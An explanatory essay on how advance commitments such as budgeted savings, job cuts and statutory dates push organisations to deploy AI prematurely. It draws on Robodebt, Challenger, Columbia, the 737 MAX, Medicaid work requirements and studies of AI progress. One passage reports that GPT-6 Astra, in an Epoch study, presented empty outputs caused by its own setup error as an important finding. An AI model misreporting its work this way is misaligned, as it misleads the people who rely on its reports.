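# Pressure to deploy AI before it is ready, and the unsafe rollouts that follow

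## What counts as deploying AI before it is ready

Premature deployment means giving an automated system a consequential role before anyone has shown that it is ready for that role. In one well-documented case, which began in March 2015, a committee of the Australian Cabinet approved an automated scheme to recover welfare overpayments, the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Officials built the scheme on the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight of the year. The results were often inaccurate, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and the demands for repayment went to people on benefits.

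That scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, used simple arithmetic, not AI. Governments and companies now make similar promises about AI, often about systems they have yet to buy, build or test. Determining whether such promises lead them to deploy immature systems, and whether people get hurt as a result, requires examining the promise, the system and the harm separately.

### Promises that come before the system

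An advance commitment is a promise that an organisation makes before anyone has shown that the AI system it relies on works. It may be a budgeted saving, an announced job cut, a launch or statutory date, or a quota for using AI. The more the organisation would lose by breaking the promise, the less room a project team has to respond when a test goes badly.

A budgeted saving is money that an organisation has already taken out of its planned spending. A ministry has promised it to the treasury or the Cabinet, and a company has promised it to its investors. If the saving doesn't arrive, the organisation has to find the same sum elsewhere or admit to a gap. *HP to cut about 6,000 jobs by 2028, ramps up AI efforts* (Babu, 2025) reports that the computer maker told investors in November 2025 to expect $1 billion in "gross run rate savings" over three years, meaning a yearly level of saving before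 subtracting the cost of achieving it. KTVU's *Palo Alto-based HP to slash up to 6,000 jobs by 2028* puts that cost at $650 million, with $250 million of it falling in fiscal 2026. HP therefore pays a large part of the cost well before the full saving is due, which gives a company in that position a reason to press on even if the technology disappoints.

Executives usually announce job cuts to investors, and staff find out at about the same time. HP plans to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by fiscal 2028 in product development, internal operations and customer support. If executives reverse such a plan before people leave, they lose some credibility and the savings they had forecast. Reversing it after people leave also means losing the severance pay and the departed staff's knowledge, and paying to recruit again.

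Some job cuts with AI in the headline are not advance commitments, though. Barclays said in October 2026 that it would cut 5% of its workforce. *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (The News International, 2026) gives the bank's reasons as organisational streamlining and efficiencies from AI. The headline of *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI* (Collins, 2026) quotes the bank's chief executive calling AI "icing on the cake". If most of those jobs would go anyway, only a small part of the plan depends on AI working. A job cut also doesn't show that the AI works. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner study in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, and the reductions did not correlate with higher returns.

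A company that has promised customers a launch date can move it, though doing so is embarrassing and may lose sales. An agency can't move a date set by statute, because only the legislature can change it. Medicaid, the joint state and federal health insurance programme for Americans on lower incomes, is the current example. A federal law of July 2025 requires many adults on the programme to work or volunteer at least 80 hours a month, or to study at least half-time, and it gave states until 1 January 2027 to start checking. *Challenges with Implementing Work Requirements*, from the health research group KFF, reports that many states said they would have to change their systems before clear federal guidance existed. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) quoted Donny Lambeth, a Republican legislator in North Carolina, calling the deadline "aggressive". Lambeth thought an extension highly unlikely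 and concluded that the state must do all it could to be on time.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the same law's work requirements will reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $326 billion over ten years and leave 4.8 million more people uninsured in 2034, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*. Such an estimate isn't binding, but it starts to work as a commitment once legislators use the projected savings to offset other spending or tax cuts.

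A deployment deadline can even cover models that do not exist yet. In a January 2026 memorandum, the head of the US Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The deadline is internal, so missing it would break no law, but the office must report every month on how fast it deploys. The memorandum also orders the department to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation.

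Managers also impose AI quotas on their staff. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies, in which 58% required a certain number of employees to use AI tools. The survey was by AI Resume Builder, a firm with an interest in the subject. Employers can drop these quotas with little consequence. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, stopped using AI use as a measure of performance and told Fortune (2026) that the company had been pushing something that "in some cases did not fit". An employee who misses a quota may face more serious consequences, such as a lower rating or a lost promotion.

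Quotas also measure the wrong thing. A University of Hong Kong case study (HKU, 2026) describes a company that required staff to put 200 queries to an AI tool. High query counts were associated with lower sales, because staff rushed or repeated queries to meet the quota, while work-related queries were associated with better results. 404 Media reported that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees cheated to climb it. Such padding wastes time but does little other damage. A quota becomes a safety problem when it leads staff to hand real decisions, or code that other people rely on, to a tool that nobody has tested for the purpose.

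### Capability and readiness

Capability is what a system can do when tested on the real task at the required quality. Readiness also includes the staff, data, legal basis, appeal routes and fallback that an organisation needs to use the system safely.

Suppose a city council buys a model to decide applications for rent support. On 2,000 old applications, the model gives the right answer 96% of the time, which meets the council's standard. The council then starts using it without training anyone to question its decisions or giving applicants a way to appeal. At 10,000 applications a year, the model will get about 400 wrong. If half of those are refusals, 200 households lose support they should have received, and the council has no way to find out which ones. The test could not have revealed this problem because it measured only the model's accuracy, which would have been the same with trained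 staff and a working appeals process.

Public bodies do sometimes look for these gaps before launch. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose assessing the institution separately from the model. They ask whether the institution has

- a clear route to approval, and a system that fits the way front-line staff work
- data that represent the people concerned and that it can actually get
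- qualified reviewers with the authority to overrule the system
- money to maintain the system after the pilot
- a legal basis, including a way for people to contest the result.

The list comes from two projects in a large public school system. In one, a model estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. Early development took about two months. Negotiating approval and access to collect data in more schools took more than six additional months, and the tool has reached only about a dozen schools. The other project screens recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Before any wider rollout, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, protocols against stigmatising labels, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff.

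Two projects in one school system cannot validate a checklist, as Legara and colleagues acknowledge. But the projects show that people can identify missing conditions in advance and hold back a promising system because of them. Some missing conditions are more serious than others. Doubt about whether the law allows the data sharing may rule out deployment altogether, while a small pilot might still be possible if operators have had little training.

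Whether a system was ready depends on what people had shown about it by the time of launch. Launching an untested system is therefore premature even if it happens to work. A later failure does not make a launch premature if the system was well tested and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem.

### Errors inside the organisation and errors that reach people

Plans to replace staff with AI tend to rest on one number, the resolution rate, which is the share of cases that a system settles correctly without a person. Companies often count a case as resolved without checking that it was settled correctly. Suppose customers bring 1,000 problems to a chatbot and 700 of the conversations end without a member of staff. If 70 of those customers got a wrong answer or gave up, the resolution rate is 63%, not 70%. A company that cut its support team by 70% based on the higher figure would have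 enough people left for 300 cases but would face 370, and those are likely to be the hard ones.

The usual remedy is human review, in which a person checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. A check made afterwards can reverse a wrongful refusal but cannot prevent it. Workload matters as much as timing, since a reviewer with 400 decisions to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. Legara and colleagues warn that where an institution lacks qualified reviewers, the review becomes "nominal" and harmful outputs reach people without a competent check.

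A member of the public affected by an error can lose an income, a treatment or an insurance policy, and usually has to get the error corrected as well. If a reviewer or a test catches the error first, the organisation loses some time. One way to catch errors before they affect the public is shadow running, which means running a system on live cases without acting on its output and counting the mistakes.

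The Medicaid deadline led to something close to this. According to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026), the Trump administration told states on 13 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, that they need not refuse or remove anyone for failing the work requirement until 1 July 2027. States must still determine who meets the requirement, starting in January. They can use the six months to test and improve their eligibility systems, according to Landi's *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (2026). The grace period is optional, so a state may still start removing people in January.

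Nebraska had begun in May 2026 without such a buffer. Preliminary figures show that more than nine in ten of the people due for renewal in July and August qualified, and that the state denied 533 people continued coverage. Only 43 lost it because they did not meet the requirement. Most of the others had not supplied proof that they were working or exempt, though some may well have been. Much of this work is data matching and paperwork rather than AI, but six states told KFF that they planned to use AI for some of it, such as processing documents or comparing records from different sources.

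### When pressure is to blame

After a rollout goes wrong, it is easy to find a promise that came before it, because nearly every large project has a budget and a date. That alone proves little. A supplier may have overstated what its product could do. The test cases may have differed from the real ones, or the staff may have made an honest mistake that another six months would not have uncovered. The record is lopsided as well, since failures attract inquiries and reporters while promises that turned out fine leave few traces. Three findings together would support the charge that pressure caused a premature deployment:

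1. The promise came before anyone had shown that the system worked.
2. Warnings existed, and they reached people who could have delayed or changed the rollout.
3. The promise was the reason those people set the warnings aside.

Budgets, statutes and press releases are dated, so the order of events is usually easy to establish. Warnings appear in test results, staff complaints and legal advice. In the Robodebt case, the advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation" dates from November 2014, according to the law journal LSJ. That was four months before the Cabinet committee gave its approval.

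Why a warning was set aside is much harder to prove, since few officials write down that they ignored advice to protect a promised figure. The best evidence is an email or meeting minutes from the time, or sworn testimony. Without any of these, it helps to look at what happened when the promise changed. If managers began to act on old warnings as soon as a date moved, the date had probably been the obstacle. If they had never heard the warnings, or had heard them and sincerely disagreed, the problem was communication or judgment, and a later deadline might have changed nothing.

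People who study or run these projects disagree about how often promises do the damage, and their positions fall roughly into three views. On one view early commitments cause unsafe rollouts, through production pressure (cost and schedule goals that make safety checks look like obstacles) and normalization of deviance (the gradual acceptance of broken safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet). On another, committing early is reasonable, because organisations seldom change without a deadline and delay does harm too, a position that the Department of War takes to the point of accepting "imperfect alignment" as the smaller risk. The remaining view is that AI is the excuse and not the cause, with companies cutting jobs for ordinary financial reasons and crediting the technology, which is the suspicion behind Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*

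## The view that early commitments cause unsafe rollouts

Many researchers who study accidents in organisations argue that competent people produce unsafe launches through a series of small decisions under pressure, each of which looks reasonable at the time. They rarely blame reckless managers. An advance commitment adds to that pressure. Once an organisation has promised a date or a saving, everyone can see the consequences of a delay, but any harm from skipping a test stays hidden until something goes wrong.

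In the strongest version of this view, everyone involved is honest. If the view is right, a well-run organisation that follows its own rules can still deploy an unsafe system, and hiring better managers won't prevent it.

### How a promise leads to an unsafe launch

Suppose an agency plans to replace its claims system in twelve months, with nine for building and three for testing. If building takes eleven months and the agency has promised the launch date to a minister, it has one month left for three months of tests. Similarly, if the agency has promised a saving and budgeted to pay its claims staff only until launch, it can't afford to run the old and new systems side by side.

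NASA was under similar schedule pressure before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA hoped to win back the support of the White House and Congress by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that this date was realistic when NASA first approved it. Delays then used up the spare time, until NASA needed to fly ten missions in under 16 months. Managers cut the scope of some tests, reduced an inspection requirement, and skipped or deferred other tests that they had previously called requirements. Headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the managers expected to be one to two months late but kept the target.

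As testing shrinks, the burden of proof tends to shift. Normally a team has to show that a system is safe enough to launch. Late in a project with a fixed date, the people asking for a delay may have to show that it is unsafe. This matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the limit for serious errors is 1%, and the team has had time to test only 100 cases, all without a serious error. A system with a true error rate of 3% would still pass such a test about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 1% would pass about 37% of the time. Nobody can show from this test whether the system meets the limit, so the decision will go against whichever side has to prove its case.

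Staff also learn which results their managers want to hear, so they report bad news later or not at all. If the promise includes job cuts, experienced people leave on the planned date, often before the new system has handled enough cases for its errors to show. The organisation then has fewer people to correct the errors when it discovers them.

Not every project goes through all of these steps. For example, a company that has promised only a launch date may keep all its staff, and can then go back to the old process fairly easily.

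### The Challenger launch

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA had advertised the shuttle as a way to make spaceflight routine and economical, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that this schedule exceeded what the programme could do. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained it, and its two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Spares were so scarce that, of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed, technicians took 45 from other shuttles. NASA was also losing skilled staff to retirements, hiring freezes and transfers while it tried to fly more often.

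The night before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stop hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. On the coldest previous launch, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past a seal on each booster. So the engineers recommended against launching at any lower temperature.

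George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation. People on the call asked Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he had no data to do so. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

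Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, and that he had not noticed the roles switch that evening. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the accident.

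The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case as an example of misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Engineers could inspect the seals only after a flight. When they found damage, they worked out what had gone wrong and applied a fix. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

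The account summarized in PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) only partly supports the case against early commitments. The summary, from a US government website on patient safety, lists two causes besides the schedule: knowledge stayed inside separate groups, and staff explained away unwelcome test results. A later launch date might not have corrected either problem.

The witnesses also disagreed about the pressure to launch. Boisjoly believed that Thiokol's management was under a lot of pressure, but Jerry Mason, the senior vice president who led the managers' discussion, told investigators that NASA's comments had made little difference to his thinking. The Presidential Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. It did describe "unrelenting pressure" from the flight schedule, but thought NASA might have coped with that if it had insisted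 on the thorough procedures it was once known for. On that reading, an ambitious promise is most dangerous in an organisation whose safety checks have already weakened.

### Why warnings don't stop the launch

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies four mechanisms from the research on such accidents to AI: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and erosion of independent oversight. Over time, production pressure moves the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, as Boisjoly and Lund described. The other three mechanisms help explain why the remaining warnings have so little effect.

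False assurance from prior success is the mistake of taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, when a dangerous system can run for a long time without an accident. Feynman put the shuttle's chance of failure at around 1% a flight. At that rate, NASA had about a 79% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a shuttle. A month without a serious complaint is similarly weak evidence that a chatbot is safe if serious errors are rare, or if the people affected don't complain.

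Structural secrecy is the loss of information that occurs because an organisation divides its work and reports through layers of managers, even if nobody hides anything. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of seal damage, and the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

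The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had a similar background. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators had got used to dealing with small faults informally, without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings and the operators couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor. Workers could easily develop the same habit around an AI system. If call-centre workers quietly correct a chatbot's mistakes, the service looks good to customers and managers, and nobody has a record of how often the chatbot was wrong. Managers may then cut the workers who were correcting it.

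Independent oversight erodes when inspectors come to rely on the people they inspect. The clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which also involved an early financial commitment. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing decided to modify the existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would oblige it to discount each plane by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required that training. AirInsight quotes the terms from a congressional report. The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017, so Boeing stood to lose money over a safety decision for more than five years.

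In those years Boeing developed MCAS, conventional software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pitched too steeply upward. Engineers later gave the software more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and Boeing judged each change acceptable. Hours after winning approval for the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Faulty sensor data then triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

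Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and some of its judgments are open to dispute. The Southwest contract is stronger evidence because it is a dated document that put a price on one safety requirement. It shows that Boeing had a motive to avoid the training, but not why anyone made a given engineering decision. The committee's staff also blamed technical design flaws and wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

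Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate at once at the companies building the most advanced AI.

### Incentives, sunk costs and unwelcome news

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a good test score can hide these problems. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of model performance. The researchers hold that safety depends on the whole organisation around a model, including what that organisation rewards people for. In AI companies they see targets that favour releases and growth, and safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch. Under such incentives, people can come to treat risk management as an end in itself and complete each step without reducing any risk.

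Kroll and colleagues also describe "rush cultures", in which people make up for delays by taking time out of safety margins. One of their examples is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The plant postponed a planned safety test for many hours, deep into the night, to keep supplying power to nearby factories trying to meet end-of-quarter production quotas. The delay created a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise. The people running the reactor bore the consequences of the factories' quotas. Something similar can happen when a head office promises investors a saving and a local team has to deliver it with an AI system it didn't choose.

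Incentives can explain why managers press on while they still expect to succeed. Escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing course because of what one has already spent or promised, helps explain why they press on once they no longer expect to. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested the idea in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which business students played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others read that someone else had chosen. All then learned how the funded division had performed and split a further $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the division funded first about $9 million or less.

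Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people put more money into a bad decision to show that it had been right. A manager who has publicly promised savings from AI has a similar reason to keep going, and so may be the wrong person to judge whether the system is ready. But Staw's subjects were students using imaginary money, so we can learn little about real companies from the size of the effect.

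Even a manager willing to change course needs accurate information. Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). Their status reports were biased 60% of the time, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40% of reports made a project look better than the manager believed it was. When several layers of managers each summarise the reports they receive, a serious warning can become a minor concern before it reaches anyone who could delay the launch.

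Harold Gehman, who chaired CAIB, found a gap of this kind at NASA. In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) quotes him as saying that every manager told the board there was no schedule pressure, while every worker said there was a lot. CAIB weighed the evidence and sided with the workers. Its interviews suggested that staff were proud of their can-do attitude and earned praise for each day they saved, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say, "We can't make that date."

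Organisations sometimes receive a warning and then change the test that produced it. According to Kroll and colleagues, an internal stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed the bank.

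### When staff leave before the errors appear

Job cuts turn a wrong forecast into a lasting problem. In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 contacts a day and each worker can handle 50, so it needs 200 workers without automation. Its planners expect a new AI system to settle 70% of contacts, which would leave 3,000 for people, so they keep 60 workers and let 140 go.

The system turns out to settle only 50% of contacts. That leaves 5,000 a day for the 60 workers, who can handle 3,000, so the backlog grows by 2,000 a day. If it takes 90 days to hire and train replacements, the backlog reaches 180,000.

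The general formula is:

daily backlog growth = contacts per day × (planned resolution rate − actual resolution rate)

Here the backlog grows by 10,000 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 2,000 a day. The formula assumes that the organisation has kept exactly enough staff for the planned rate, that nobody gives up waiting (which would shorten the queue), and that nobody makes contact twice about the same problem (which would lengthen it). Even if the real rate were 65%, only five points below the forecast, the backlog would grow by 500 a day and reach 45,000 after 90 days.

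Rehiring 40 people brings the service to 100 workers, which is enough to stop the backlog from growing but not to reduce it. At 5,000 contacts a day, someone who joins the queue at that point waits 36 days for an answer. Another 20 workers can clear 1,000 old contacts a day, so catching up takes 180 days. A forecast that was wrong by 20 percentage points has disrupted the service for about nine months.

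A forecast that is too low does much less harm. If the system settled 90% of contacts, the service would need only 20 workers, and 40 of the 60 it kept would have too little to do. The organisation would pay some unnecessary wages until it moved them to other work, but no customer would wait longer. When the forecast is too high, much of the harm falls on the people in the queue, who may be waiting for a refund, a prescription or a benefit payment.

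The backlog also puts new pressure on managers. With 180,000 people waiting, they may be tempted to let the AI system handle cases it previously passed to staff, which are likely to be the cases it handles worst. A failed rollout can therefore lead to a second premature deployment, with even less time for testing.

### Accidents chosen after the fact

The main weakness of this view is that its evidence comes mostly from disasters, while early promises that turned out well leave few records. Suppose 1,000 organisations make early promises about AI, and 10 of them cause serious harm. A researcher who studies only those 10 will find an early promise every time, even though the other 990 also made promises and caused no serious harm. To find out whether the promises mattered, the researcher would also need to study similar organisations that made none. If 10 in 1,000 of those caused serious harm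 too, the promises made no difference, but if only two did, early promises may have multiplied the risk by five.

Barkett and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organisations that have not had an accident don't open their records in the same way. They write that the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also concede that the conditions they see in AI companies are consistent with normalization of deviance but don't prove it, since the same facts would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

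This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the cases can support. They show in some detail how a promise can contribute to an unsafe launch, without showing how likely that is for the next organisation that announces a saving from AI. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That makes it less likely that NASA was a special case, but the studies still lack a comparison with projects that faced less pressure.

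They propose tracking how AI companies revise their safety policies as a partial test of whether the companies are learning or letting their standards slip. Revisions should follow new safety information in the first case and competitors' moves in the second. The same idea would work for a single rollout. Anyone with access to the records could check whether managers changed the test criteria after learning something about the system or after learning that the rollout date was at risk.

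It is also uncertain how well lessons from shuttles and aircraft apply to AI in offices. Engineers could inspect a damaged seal, while an AI system's errors may be scattered across thousands of decisions. An office system usually causes harm one case at a time, which gives managers a chance to stop before the total becomes large. But a wrongly refused claim doesn't lead to a presidential commission, as a shuttle accident did, so the harm can also continue longer before anyone notices the pattern.

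Even the investigators of these accidents did not conclude that organisations should stop setting dates. CAIB called deadlines an important management tool and said that aggressive schedules are often "a sign of a healthy institution". It recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly check whether deadlines were adding risks that NASA had not recognised and accepted.

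## The view that committing early is reasonable

Managers who promise savings or launch dates before a system works often know they are taking a risk but think waiting is riskier. An organisation that won't commit until a technology is proven may never change. It may miss faults that only real use would reveal, or spend two years planning around a system that is out of date by the time it arrives. Meanwhile, people who would have benefited from a better service go without it.

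### Deadlines as a way to get things done

Changing how an organisation works takes effort from people who gain little from it. The finance department has to pay for the old and new systems at once, the lawyers have to approve new uses of data, and experienced staff have to write down what they know. Without a deadline, each group can reasonably put off its work until the others have done theirs. Publicly promising a date makes it embarrassing for any group to hold up the work.

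OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in autumn 2025, when it announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

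This was an unusually safe promise. OpenAI chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, and no one would have lost a service if it had failed. The definition was also loose. In October, OpenAI's coding agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An intern who works under direction can be useful at that rate. But a company that took "research intern" to mean a replacement for junior researchers, and cut its staff to match, would soon have been understaffed.

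An organisation can get much of the benefit of a deadline without promising a result. Committing to finish a trial by March gives its finance department and lawyers the same reason to hurry as committing to save money from April.

### Faults that only real use reveals

OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Its main reason is that no laboratory can foresee all the ways people will use or misuse a system. It also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

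Arithmetic supports the first reason. Suppose a fault affects one case in 10,000. A test on 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of finding it. A service that handles 10,000 cases a day will produce the fault once a day on average, and is almost certain to produce it within a week.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in quick stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, some organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The company also tested the model with a new evaluation based on a past incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

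A fault can occur every day without anyone noticing it, though. Iterative deployment works best when users can recognize a fault, report it easily and go elsewhere in the meantime, and when the developer can quickly correct or withdraw the system. Those conditions hold for a chatbot user who gets a bad recipe, but not for someone whose benefit claim an automated system has wrongly refused. That person may not know the refusal was a mistake, can't take the claim to another agency, and may wait months for a correction.

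Shadow running would reveal many of the same faults on live cases without refusing anyone. But it can't show how people will behave once the system's decisions count, such as whether they will give up after a refusal or learn to word their claims differently. To find that out, an organisation has to put the system into use, though it can start with a small group.

### The people who wait

Delay also harms people, but they are hard to identify because nobody records whom an earlier launch would have helped.

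Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month and takes 60 days to decide each one. A new AI system would take 20 days, but each month it would wrongly refuse 20 people whom staff would have approved, and each of them would need another 200 days to win an appeal. The other 980 people would get their decisions 40 days sooner, reducing total waiting time by 39,200 days. The 20 would each wait 160 days longer than they do now, adding 3,200 days. So for each month the office delays introducing the system, claimants wait 36,000 more days in total.

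People who make this argument compare the new system with the current service, whose staff are slow and also make mistakes, rather than with a perfect system. By that standard, an office may do more harm by holding back an imperfect system than by launching it.

Critics can accept these numbers and still object to the launch. The 980 gain a little over a month each, while the 20 go without money for more than five extra months. The total also assumes that all 20 appeal. If ten of them give up, those ten lose the benefit altogether, and the time saved for other people doesn't make up for that.

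Testing can be worth a delay even if only the total waiting time matters. If one more month of testing would cut wrongful refusals from 20 a month to two, 18 people a month would wait 20 days instead of 220. That saves 3,600 days of waiting a month, so after ten months the extra testing would have saved as many days as the delay added.

OpenAI makes a similar case for automating AI research. In its September post, the company argues that automation could make advanced AI cheaper for people worldwide and help researchers make AI systems safe. But it adds that these benefits do not make rapid self-improvement by AI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

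### How fast AI is improving

Some defenders of early commitments also argue that AI improves too quickly for anyone to plan around today's systems. The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling about every seven months, but it now doubles about every four, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the faster rate, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. A company that spends two years installing a system designed around the weaknesses of today's models may find that most of those weaknesses have gone.

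In November 2026 METR published evidence that progress had sped up further at one leading company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff had spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the benchmark estimate behind this conclusion, which is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

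METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who already expected rapid progress, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that neither result was surprising.

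The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative. Still, the argument for committing early doesn't depend on acceleration, because a plan based on today's models would become outdated even at the older pace.

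Epoch AI, a research group, gave AI models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it expects of its employees. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. The six included the two models that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

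Models that fail a task may still do much of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in an earlier round of their study, in October, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They count that as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. They also suspect that models tend to meet the easier criteria first, so the last 35% may take more than 35% of the effort.

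One of the October failures would have been hard for a manager to spot from the write-up alone. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The study also contains some evidence for the optimists. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, its test will continue to show failures no matter how good the models become.

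### Why average progress doesn't give a date for one task

METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible. METR estimated how fast models were improving, mostly on tasks with clear answers, while Epoch checked whether finished work was good enough to use. A firm that wants to replace part of its staff needs to know when a model will do one particular job reliably, and it can't learn that from either study.

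Averages hide large differences between tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human intervention, up from 23% in March. But the company's estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The average would have badly misled a firm whose work resembled writing that code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

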